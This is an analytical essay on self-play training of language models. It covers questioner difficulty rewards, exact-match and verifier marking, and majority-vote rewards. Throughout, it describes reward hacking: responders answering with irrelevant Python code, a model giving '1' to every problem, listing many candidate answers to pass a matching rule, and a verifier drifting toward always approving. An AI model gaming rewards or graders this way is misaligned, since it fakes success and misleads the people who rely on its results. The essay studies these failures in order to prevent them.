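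The success rate at which the questioner's reward should peak depends partly on how reliable the marking is. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the correct output, so one success in eight attempts shows that the task is solvable, barring a lucky guess. Rewarding such tasks makes sense because they leave the responder the most room to improve. In SPELL, the same result could mean that the verifier wrongly accepted one answer, or that one answer happened to match a faulty reference answer. A reward that peaks at middling success rates helps avoid these cases, but it also discourages some hard but valid questions.

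### The curves in training

Yang and colleagues trained SPELL with each of the three curves. With the Gaussian, the model's entropy stayed more stable, its responses grew longer at a more controlled pace, and its final pass rate was the highest. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time.

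A difficulty reward can stop working when the responder's entropy is low. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, in an experiment on a system that learns to prove theorems. They trained the responder with CISPO, which compares answers within a group, as GRPO does. The responder's entropy fell quickly, and its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the questioner earns nothing. The questioner stopped learning, and the system solved about as many problems as CISPO did without self-play. Stable entropy is therefore a useful sign in SPELL, although it doesn't show that the questions are good.

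Yang and colleagues also varied the width of their curve. The average score fell from 47.2 to 45.7 when they raised the standard deviation to 0.5/2, and to 46.9 when they lowered it to 0.5/6. The wider curve gives a reward of 0.32 at a success rate of one in eight and 0.61 at one in four, fairly close to R-Zero's 0.25 and 0.50. The 1.5-point loss therefore roughly indicates how much the score might fall if SPELL used R-Zero's curve. As in the memory ablation, most of the loss came from the pooled multi-hop tests, where the score fell by 3.7 points.

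The narrower curve gives a reward of only 0.01 at a success rate of one in four, yet the score hardly changed. Training doesn't seem very sensitive to the exact width once the curve is narrow enough. Yang and colleagues chose 0.5/3 because 99.7% of normally distributed data lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and here that interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. But nothing suggests that success rates are normally distributed, so the rule is better understood as a convenient way to pick a width.

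Eight answers also give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the true probability of success is 0.5, exactly four of the eight answers succeed 27% of the time. In 29% of cases, at most two or at least six succeed, and the questioner receives a reward of 0.32 or less for a question of ideal difficulty. More answers per question would reduce this noise, but SPELL scored only slightly higher with sixteen answers (47.0) than with four (46.4). Changing the number of answers also alters the training of the responder and the verifier, so these runs don't isolate the effect on the questioner.

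A reward that peaks at one half doesn't keep improving a model indefinitely. Huang and colleagues used R-Zero's reward throughout, but the mathematics score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at 27.4 after the first iteration and was 25.2 after the fourth. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose for three iterations, then fell from 49.1 to 46.5. Both models finished above their starting scores. The declines have several possible causes, including the repetition that R-Diverse addresses.

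### Frozen questioners and malformed questions

Changing the reward curve makes sense only if training the questioner is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues tested this by freezing the questioner, which caused the 4.6-point drop mentioned earlier, about half of the gain from self-play training. Scores fell by 12.2 points on the pooled multi-hop tests, 2.9 each on Frames and LongBench-V2, and 0.3 on DocMath.

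R-Zero provides a similar comparison. With a 4-billion-parameter model, questions from an untrained questioner raised the mathematics score from 42.6 to 45.0, while those from a trained questioner raised it to 49.9 (49.1 elsewhere in the paper). With an 8-billion-parameter model, the untrained questioner raised the score from 48.6 to 52.1 and the trained one raised it to 53.7. The gain from the untrained questioner was therefore about a third of the gain from the trained one for the smaller model, and about two-thirds for the larger model.

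In theorem-proving experiments, Bailey and colleagues found that the version with a frozen questioner solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning, but fewer than any version with a trained questioner that worked from the unsolved problems. As the responder improved, it mastered the range of problems that the frozen questioner tended to write, and fewer and fewer of the new problems were suitable for training, which may explain why the frozen version solved fewer problems than those with a trained questioner.

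Together these results are good evidence that training the questioner helps, but weaker evidence that the difficulty reward does, because freezing SPELL's questioner also removes the effect of the penalties for malformed questions and for questions that don't need the documents. A better test would train the questioner with both penalties but give every other question the same reward. The run with the wider curve comes closer to this, and it lost 1.5 points instead of 4.6.

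Yang and colleagues tested the format penalty separately. Removing it lowered the average score by 1.1 points. Scores fell by 3.8 on the pooled tests and 2.2 on LongBench-V2, but rose by 1.5 on Frames and 0.2 on DocMath. The penalty is probably useful, but the results are mixed and come from one model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

SPELL subtracts the batch's mean reward from each questioner reward and divides by the standard deviation. A batch of four questions shows how the penalty works: one has a success rate of one half, one gets a single correct answer, one gets no correct answers, and one can't be parsed by the system.

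| Question | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if a malformed question earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers succeed | 1 | +1.38 | +1.73 |
| One in eight succeeds | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.45 |
| None succeeds | 0 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| Malformed | −1 | −1.44 | −0.64 |

The penalty makes the update mainly discourage the malformed question. Without it, the malformed question scores no worse than one that is too hard, and the update also discourages the hard but solvable question. The effect depends on the batch, and when many questions are malformed, even one that nobody can answer gets a positive advantage.

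### Wrong reference answers

Yang and colleagues claim a further benefit for the Gaussian curve, which is that it suppresses questions with wrong reference answers. The argument has four premises:

1. If the reference answer is wrong and the responder can't work it out, its answers match only by chance, so the success rate is near zero.
2. If the responder makes the same mistake as the questioner, its answers match consistently, so the success rate is near one.
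3. Questions with wrong reference answers typically fall into one of these two cases.
4. The Gaussian gives very little reward near zero and near one.

The conclusion is that the questioner has little to gain from writing questions with wrong reference answers, so training won't favour them.

The fourth premise is simple arithmetic, and it does distinguish SPELL's curve from Absolute Zero's. If one of eight answers matches a wrong reference by luck, the questioner earns 0.08 under SPELL's curve and 0.875 under Absolute Zero's. This problem rarely arises in Absolute Zero, because its reference answers come from running code. But the difference is a reason against using Absolute Zero's curve in a system like SPELL, where the model writes the reference answers.

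The first premise depends on how many answers are plausible. A random guess is very unlikely to match a wrong revenue figure. But if the responder guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question, its success rate is about 0.25, and the questioner earns 0.38 on average because a few lucky guesses can bring the rate close to one half. With two options, the questioner earns 0.68.

The second premise holds only if the responder repeats a mistake either always or never. The questioner and the responder share parameters, so they tend to misread the same things, but SPELL samples answers partly at random. If a table has a confusing layout, the model may read the wrong column in half of its attempts. If the questioner made the same mistake in the reference answer, four of the eight answers will match it. The questioner then earns the full reward. The four mistaken answers get an advantage of +1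 and the four correct answers get −1, so the update teaches the model to read the wrong column.

This is also the main problem with the third premise. Even if most questions with wrong references start out near zero or one, the questioner's training selects for questions near one half. Any kind of faulty question that lands there becomes more common, so the premise can hold for the untrained questioner and fail later. Questions about confusing tables are a likely case, because the model is uncertain about them.

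Even where the argument holds, only the questioner's updates are protected. SPELL trains the responder on every group that contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers, however small the questioner's reward. If a single answer matches a wrong reference answer, the questioner's reward is 0.08, but the matching answer still gets an advantage of about +2.65.

A direct test would be to have people or a stronger model check the reference answers to generated questions, then compare error rates across success rates. If the argument is right, the errors should follow a U-shaped curve, with few at intermediate success rates. The better entropy and pass rate under the Gaussian reward are compatible with that prediction, but better-targeted difficulty would also explain them.

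### A question with two defensible answers

A reference answer can also be one of several right answers. Suppose the questioner asks by what percentage a company's revenue grew last year. The annual report gives growth of 12% as reported and 9% at constant exchange rates. The questioner picks 12% as its reference answer. The responder answers 12% four times and 9% four times.

The verifier doesn't see the documents, so it has no reason to accept 9%. The success rate is 0.5, which earns the questioner the maximum reward of 1, even though the disagreement comes from wording that would also confuse a careful reader.

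When a question has two readings and the answers split evenly between them, agreement is 0.5 and R-Zero gives a reward of 1, as SPELL does. Absolute Zero gives 0.5, which is less than it gives a question that only one answer gets right. SPELL's and R-Zero's curves are therefore weak because they favour questions with two readings, and Absolute Zero's is weak because it favours questions on which answers look correct only rarely and by accident.

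If the reference answers always use reported growth, the responder learns that convention. Its success rate approaches 1, and the questioner earns less for such questions, as with any question the responder has mastered. But if the reference is reported growth for one company and constant-currency growth for the next, the updates push in opposite directions and the responder can't do reliably better than half. As long as its success rate stays near half, these questions keep earning the full reward. Clear questions eventually become easy, so over a long run ambiguous ones earn the questioner more.

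Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and R-Zero excludes questions with very low agreement when it builds the responder's training set. It would still keep the revenue question, because about five of ten answers agree and R-Zero keeps questions on which three to seven do.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the questioner for disagreement among several responders instead of for one responder's uncertainty. This could reduce the influence of one model's quirks. But two competent models can also interpret an ambiguous question differently, so their disagreement, like one model's uncertainty, doesn't show whether the question is difficult or ambiguous. Telling these apart requires evaluating the question itself.

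### Adding a score for quality

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested one way to reward useful difficulty in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, using a system from Meta that trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow everyday instructions. The questioner writes an instruction, the responder writes several responses, and a separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores them. In the basic version, LSP-Zero, the questioner's reward is the negative of the average score. This reward doesn't peak at medium difficulty, so the questioner gains from any instruction that makes the responses worse, including an unreasonable one. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages complete gibberish.

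In some experiments, this game eventually "degenerate[d] into an adversarial nonsense". Often, the responder engaged in reward hacking by answering most instructions with Python code, whether or not they called for it, because the reward model in use at the time gave such responses high scores.

The full version, LSP, adds a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model reads each instruction and response and awards one point for each of seven criteria. Two concern the instruction: the task must be identifiable, and the instruction must be clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the response, including whether it answers the question and whether the user will probably like its style. The rewards become

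responder's reward = reward model's score + quality score

questioner's reward = −(average reward model's score) + average quality score

Both roles are now rewarded for a sensible exchange, so the questioner no longer gains from everything that lowers the responder's reward. Kuba and colleagues report that this change let them continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

Kuba and colleagues measured the results on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which GPT-4o compares a model's responses with those of the original Llama model. The original model would win about a third of the comparisons with itself, because ties make up another third. Self-play from the original model reached a win rate of 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it. They also started from a model that had already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, and had a win rate of 40.9%. Self-play lowered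 this to 40.0% without the quality score and raised it to 43.1% with it.

The 0.5-point difference in the first experiment is too small to show much. The 3.1-point difference in the second is better evidence, although the gains were uneven. The win rate on Vicuna, a group of conversational instructions, rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, while performance on another group, Koala, got worse.

Neither experiment shows the degeneration that motivated the quality score. The Python responses appeared with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, but Kuba and colleagues ran their final comparisons with a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2. They found that higher rewards from the older model did not improve AlpacaEval scores for any of their methods. The newer reward model may therefore have done as much as the quality score to prevent hacking. Testing each reward model with and without the quality score, and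 counting irrelevant Python responses, would separate the two effects.

The criteria also don't assess whether an instruction is feasible. In one example after 1,000 iterations, the questioner asked for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank. The request is clear and specific, so it could earn both points for the instruction. The ambiguous revenue question would probably lose at most one point of seven, and only if the frozen model detected the ambiguity.

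### Multiplying difficulty by quality

Bailey and colleagues, at Stanford University, use a stricter combination in their theorem-proving system, Self-Guided Self-Play. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so wrong answers can't earn rewards. The aim is to solve as many of a fixed set of 3,323 problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, the questioner writes a simpler, related problem that should help with it. The responder attempts each problem eight times.

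The difficulty reward resembles Absolute Zero's. It is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem's success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch, and otherwise it is one minus the success rate. A third role, the Guide, then reads the original problem and the new one and gives three ratings: relevance from 0 to 5, redundancy of the premises as 0 or 1, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise the rewards are

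Guide's score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

questioner's reward = difficulty reward × Guide's score

Suppose the responder solves a new problem in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty reward is 0.75. If the Guide rates the problem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no redundant premises, the problem's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the questioner's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the conclusion has a complexity of 3, the reward is zero, even if the difficulty is suitable. Language Self-Play adds the two parts of the reward, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

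The Guide starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the other two roles. At first it followed the required output format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini and then froze its weights.

Without the Guide, the questions degenerated after about 4 million model outputs, when the questioner began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". The share of such problems rose from below 10%, the rate in the original set, to over 80%, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. A responder can prove "A or B or C" by proving any one part, so the questioner can probably adjust the difficulty by adding clauses, without introducing new mathematics. More of these problems were at a suitable difficulty than with the Guide, so the responder had more training data, but it solved fewer of the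 original problems. With the Guide, the share of "or" problems and the length of the conclusions both stayed close to their original levels.

Removing the Guide changed the questions much more than it reduced the number of solved problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve, which gave 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. These estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit, so the 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which makes a real benefit more likely. The version without it still did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning. That advantage disappeared when the researchers also stopped showing the questioner the unsolved problems, so working from real target problems contributed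 more than the quality score did.

A SPELL run of about 9,000 questions with eight answers each produces roughly 72,000 answers. That is less than 2% of what the theorem prover had produced when its questions degenerated. The two systems are too different for an exact comparison, but a difficulty reward could look safe in a run as short as SPELL's and still fail in a longer one.

Human inspection also contributed to the Guide's success. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the generated problems, and repeatedly changed the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. They explicitly mentioned statements joined by "or" in the final complexity scale. The low share of such statements shows that the Guide can enforce a rule against a known flaw, but it is weaker evidence that the Guide would catch a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for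 the hardest problems, because the kinds of problem that help will change as the responder improves.

SPELL would need different criteria, since relevance to an unsolved theorem has no equivalent there. For the revenue question, a judge would have to search the documents for a second answer that fits the wording. If it found the 9% figure and gave the question a quality score of zero, multiplying the reward by that score would reduce it from 1 to 0. The judge would have to be better at spotting ambiguity than the questioner was at avoiding it, which is hard to guarantee when both are copies of the same model.

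## Rewarding answers by rule and by majority vote

The questioner's reward depends on the responder's success rate, so it can only be as accurate as the marking of the answers. A marking method can accept a wrong answer, which trains the model towards the mistake, or reject a correct answer, which trains the model away from it. SPELL marks answers with a text-matching rule and a verifier, while systems such as R-Zero use a majority vote.

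### Matching the reference answer

SPELL's original matching rule accepted fragments such as "The answer is" because the questioner's prompt allows a reference answer to be a phrase or a sentence, so one might read "The answer is 12%". The responder could write the first three words without reading the documents, and they work for every reference answer that begins the same way.

Yang and colleagues fixed this with cover exact match, which reverses the test. The response must now contain the whole reference answer, so "The answer is" earns nothing. But the rule checks only whether the reference answer is present, not what the response says about it. Taken literally, it gives these results when the reference answer is "12%":

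| Response | Cover exact match | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew by 12%. | accepts | yes |
| Revenue grew by twelve per cent. | rejects | yes |
| Revenue grew by 9%, 10%, 11% or 12%. | accepts | no, it doesn't choose |
| Revenue grew by 9%, not 12%. | accepts | no |
| Revenue grew by 112%. | accepts | no |

The third response is the most worrying because it suggests a general strategy of listing every plausible answer. Listing every whole percentage from 1 to 100 takes only a few hundred tokens, and SPELL allows its non-reasoning models about 4,000. The strategy also works for dates, yes-or-no questions and any question with a short list of plausible names. It works badly for a figure such as 48.37, because there are too many similar values to list.

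The model would have to write such a list of candidate answers by chance before training could reinforce it. But if one of eight responses did so and the other seven failed, that response would get an advantage of about +2.65. SPELL's final test would not reliably reveal the problem, because for free-form questions it also accepts any response that contains the correct answer. Mathematics systems usually avoid this problem by comparing only the final answer, which the model writes inside a marked box. SPELL could do the same, or count how many different candidate answers each response contains.

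None of SPELL's ablations restores the looser rule, so the claim that cover exact match is essential rests on the exploratory runs. No ablation is needed to show that the looser rule was exploitable, but other fixes could have worked as well. When Yang and colleagues replaced cover exact match with gpt-oss-120b as an outside judge, the average score stayed at 47.2.

### Accepting an answer if either judge accepts it

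SPELL's reward is the higher of the two results, each of which is 0 or 1:

responder's reward = max(result of the rule, verifier's majority vote)

This allows correct paraphrases such as "twelve per cent" to pass. It also lets through a list of candidates that the rule accepts, even if the verifier rejects it, and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, even if the rule rejects it.

Suppose the rule accepts 5% of wrong answers and the verifier accepts 10%, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them accepts a wrong answer is

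1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, or 14.5%

The exact overlap between the rule's mistakes and the verifier's matters little here. The rate would be 10% if the verifier also made all of the rule's mistakes, and 15% if it made none of them.

The benefit is that fewer right answers are rejected. Suppose the rule also rejects 20% of right answers and the verifier rejects 10%, again independently. Both then reject the same right answer only 2% of the time. The table applies these invented rates to 100 answers, 25 of them right, and compares four ways of marking them.

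| An answer earns a reward if | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards going to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rule accepts it | 20 | 3.8 | 16% |
| the verifier accepts it | 22.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| either accepts it (SPELL) | 24.5 | 10.9 | 31% |
| both accept it | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |

SPELL's method rewards nearly all right answers, but almost a third of its rewards go to wrong ones. Requiring both judges to accept an answer would almost eliminate rewards for wrong answers, but it would also reject 28% of right ones. These rates will change during training, because the responder is rewarded for wrong answers that exploit a weakness in either judge.

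To find out how much the verifier contributes, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without it, once with cover exact match as the only reward and once with the outside judge:

| Version | DocMath | Frames | Three pooled multi-hop tests | LongBench-V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play training | 38.4 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| Rule and verifier | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |
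| Rule only | 39.4 | 46.6 | 60.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| Outside judge and verifier | 47.1 | 48.0 | 61.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Outside judge only | 47.0 | 47.2 | 61.1 | 31.3 | 46.7 |

With only the rule, the average score falls by 3.2 points. On DocMath it falls by 6.4 points, leaving the model just 1.0 above its starting score. Yang and colleagues attribute the overall loss to the rule, which tends to reject correct answers written in a different form. This is plausible for financial calculations, where 0.125 and 12.5% can be the same answer and two people may round differently. Financial questions also made up over 70% of the solvable questions in the first ten steps, so marking them incorrectly would affect much of the early training.

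The rule isn't always this harmful. The model trained on questions from DeepSeek-R1 also had cover exact match as its only reward, yet scored 45.0 on DocMath. Its training set contained only questions for which gpt-oss-120b judged that DeepSeek's answers as questioner and as responder agreed. The verifier may therefore be compensating for the untidy reference answers that a 7-billion-parameter model writes for itself. With the outside judge, removing the verifier lowers the score by only 0.5 points. SPELL evidently needs at least one judge that can recognise a paraphrase, but that judge doesn't have to be the model in training.

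This ablation concerns right answers that were rejected, and it doesn't show that the verifier prevents reward hacking. Under the combined reward, the verifier can't reduce the number of wrong answers accepted and may increase it. Over about seventy updates, the benefit of accepting more right answers seems to have outweighed the harm of accepting more wrong ones. A longer run would give the responder more time to find wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

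### Rewarding the most common answer

R-Zero trains its responder with a majority-vote reward, which needs neither a reference answer nor a verifier. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one in its group and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding the majority answer can work because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Among 32 responses, the right answer will appear about 13 times and each wrong one about three times. The vote will nearly always pick the right answer, even though most responses are wrong. The reward is then almost as accurate as one based on the true answer, and the model can learn to give the majority answer on its first attempt.

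The trouble starts when the errors don't scatter. Suppose the true answer is 42, and of eight responses five give 40 and three give 42. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so GRPO gives these advantages:

- each response with the wrong answer 40: (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +0.77
- each response with the right answer 42: (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −1.29

If the true answer were the reference, the right responses would get +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Using the majority answer instead reverses every sign, so the update makes 40 more likely and 42 less likely. This also makes 40 more likely to win the vote again at the next attempt.

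Once all eight responses give 40, the update for that question becomes zero. Agreement on this wrong answer is also stable, because the reward penalizes any response that departs from it. If one response later returns to 42, it gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38. Agreement on 42 would be stable for the same reason.

*JURY-RL* (2026) notes that as the majority grows, the advantage of the responses that agree shrinks to zero while the penalty for dissent grows without limit. In a group of 32 with a single dissenter, that penalty is about −5.6. The penalty grows because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but models can collapse without this step. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed under RLOO, which only subtracts the average reward of the other responses and so gives a lone dissenter −1 in a group of any size.

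He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this process leads. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without true answers.) They consider training with a penalty for drifting from the model's current behaviour, whose strength is β. If the model fully optimised the reward from one vote, the odds of the majority answer would change as follows:

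new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

An actual update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. If each round doubled the odds, an answer that began at 5 to 3 would go to 10 to 3, 20 to 3 and 40 to 3, raising its probability from 63% to 77%, 87% and 93%. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, in the limit, the model gives the initial majority answer every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the most likely answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is true.

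The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is reasonable for large groups but not for small ones. If a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer wins outright in about 17% of groups of eight, and another 23% end in a tie. A few early wins by chance could therefore put the right answer permanently ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

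### When one answer fits every question

The argument so far covers one question at a time, and its worst outcome is a model that becomes consistently wrong on questions it already usually got wrong. Shafayat and colleagues observed a worse collapse. After 1,200 updates on the large set of competition problems, their model gave the final answer 1 to every problem, including those it had previously solved.

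The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 16 problems per update. The majority vote counted only responses with a readable final answer. With each of the three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. For the large set, that peak was about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training on true answers.

In training on the large set, accuracy peaked after the model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. The decline therefore began during the first pass through the data, so repeated practice on the same problems can't explain it. The model's distance from its original behaviour jumped at the same time. The training included a small penalty for that distance, but it didn't prevent the collapse. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed on this set. Training on one of the smaller sets, the 12,000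 problems of MATH, was stable at first but collapsed after more than two passes.

A model that answers 1 to every problem earns the full reward without doing any mathematics. The true answers differ from problem to problem, so this strategy would earn almost no reward if the reward were based on them.

The model can collapse in this way while still reasoning correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after 846 steps with a majority-vote reward on science problems. One correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer and earn the full reward. Cover exact match could miss this failure if it searched the whole response, because the correct answer appears in the reasoning.

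Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. The simplest was to stop early. They held back 1% of the problems, about 170, with their true answers, and monitored accuracy on those. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the small sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. Stopping early preserves the gains, but it ends training and requires some true answers.

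They also took the votes only once, from the model before training, and kept the winning answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the original method's. With fixed labels, the model can't earn rewards by changing the majority answer, so it no longer benefits from answering 1 to everything. It can still learn the starting model's mistakes.

The third approach, a curriculum of easier problems, used only the easiest third of the large set. The researchers chose these problems either by how often the model was right or by how often its answers agreed. The second criterion needs no true answers. Three passes through either subset produced no collapse, and the model performed about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers. But three passes through a third of the problems is only as much training as one pass through all of them. The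 reward also rose quickly to about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers expect collapse could still happen with more training.

A subset one-third the size may also be safer simply because it is smaller. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Training on a random third of the problems would have helped separate the effects of difficulty and size.

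Both explanations imply problems for self-play. A questioner supplies new problems throughout training, so the training set is never small. The usual difficulty reward also favours questions on which about half of the answers agree, whereas the curriculum that delayed the collapse kept those with the most agreement. The model learns most from questions with about half agreement when the marking is accurate, but a majority vote is also least reliable on them.

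### When agreement tracks the truth

Several experiments show that training on majority votes can bring large gains. One method, TTRL, trains on the test problems without seeing their answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2%, a result cited in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). Shafayat and colleagues also trained on unlabelled test problems and saw no fall in accuracy, although their gains over ordinary voting were smaller.

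According to He and colleagues, such rewards work when the model's initial confidence tracks correctness. The reward adds no information about which answers are correct, so training makes the model give the answers it already favours more consistently. This raises accuracy if those answers are mostly right and entrenches errors if they are mostly wrong.

To test this, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same collection of competition problems with a majority-vote reward. At first this matched or beat training on true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words, and tuned four settings for each of the five methods. Nearly every version eventually got worse. One reward led to very short responses and two led to repetitive text, while majority voting declined more gradually. With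 the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. That is several times as many passes as in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, so careful tuning may delay the collapse considerably, though the two groups used different models.

He and colleagues also trained the model on single problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These results fit their account well, although they come from a confidence reward rather than a majority vote.

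Another experiment fits it less well. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Every copy then began to solve two other problems that the model had previously got wrong. The researchers explain that training made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever its preferences are sound. However, they had chosen two test problems that the model could already learn to solve when trained on them directly, so the result shows that training on one problem can improve answers to others, but not how often it does.

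### Why many wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues propose that this kind of transfer happens because a model adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies them to one shared set of parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, but many wrong votes do harm when they push the parameters in the same direction.

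Random mistakes in the marking show why. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped to 1 − r. The expected reward is

(1 − ε) × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of the rewards are wrong at random, the expected update is 40% of its proper size but still points in the right direction.

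The researchers checked this by measuring how closely the update from each set of rewards lined up with the update from true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Each comparison kept the number of mistakes the same and changed only their pattern. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule that rejected the longest right responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the value was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

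Real votes behaved like the random flips. On five models, the expected update from voting pointed, within the margin of error, in the same direction as the update from true answers. In the first training batch of 256 problems, the vote was wrong on 76, but the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of those. After 20 updates, the model's majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 hardest test problems where it had been wrong, none of which it had trained on.

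Training on majority votes still produced a worse model than training on true answers. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes thus mainly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often, while training on true answers also made the majority answer more accurate.

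These runs are also much too short to rule out a collapse. They lasted about 20 updates, and the model's outputs became sharply more random after the fifteenth. The errors from successive updates added up slightly faster than independent errors would. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

Their account nevertheless helps to explain the later collapse. Giving 40 instead of 42 on one problem and misreading a diagram on another are errors with little in common, but once a model starts to favour the answer 1 on every problem, its wrong votes all have a similar effect on training and no longer cancel. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* supports this by showing that the collapse disappeared when a direction of change shared by all the problems was removed from label-free training, and returned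 when that direction was restored.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems to keep errors from becoming correlated. A self-play questioner can provide fresh problems, but variety is harder to achieve, as the repetition in R-Zero shows. If three types of question make up more than half of a batch and the model has a mistaken method for one of them, the same error will appear in many votes at once. A penalty for repetition may therefore make the rewards more reliable as well as the practice more varied, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

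The researchers also recommend taking votes from the current model. In their measurements, fixed labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered much less of the correct update. This finding can be reconciled with the success of fixed labels in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, because it concerns the quality of individual updates, while theirs concerns stability over hundreds of them. A model may learn more from fresh votes at first, but they may destabilize training later. A system could refresh its labels only occasionally, though how often would have to be found by experiment.

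### Making a wrong majority less likely to win

Some newer methods change how the vote works. Co-Reward, which He and colleagues include in their survey, also asks the model a rephrased version of each question and rewards a response for matching the majority answer to either version. This should reduce errors that depend on the wording of a question. Co-Reward doesn't protect against a model that always answers 1, because rephrasing doesn't change that answer.

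*JURY-RL* selects a candidate answer by majority vote but rewards it only if a formal proof confirms it. If the proof attempt fails, the system uses a fallback reward that sums to zero across the group of responses and still distinguishes between them as long as the remaining answers differ. The model can then keep learning from the question without being rewarded for an unconfirmed majority answer. This addresses the central weakness of voting, but only for problems whose answers can be proved formally.

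For a question about a set of web pages, no such proof exists. Voting on the responder's answers would also be difficult, because correct answers can differ in wording and the system would first have to decide which ones match. SPELL's reference answers partly avoid both problems. A responder that answered 1 to every question would fail whenever the reference answer was something else. If the questioner started writing only questions whose answer was 1, the responder would always succeed and the questioner's reward would fall to zero. However, SPELL does use a majority-vote reward for its verifier, which outputs only yes or no, so a verifier that always output yes would always match the majority.

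## Checking the verifier against a rule

A SPELL verifier would match its own majority vote equally reliably if it always answered yes or always answered no. In the exploratory runs, it drifted towards yes, a failure that Yang and colleagues call "verifier self-delusion". To counter this, SPELL's consistency check compares the votes with the text-matching rule before they are used for training.

### How approval spreads

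Suppose the reference answer is 12%, the responder writes 9%, and the verifier wrongly accepts it in five of eight judgments. As with the vote for 40 over 42, each mistaken yes gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct no gets −1.29, so the update makes the verifier more likely to accept 9%.

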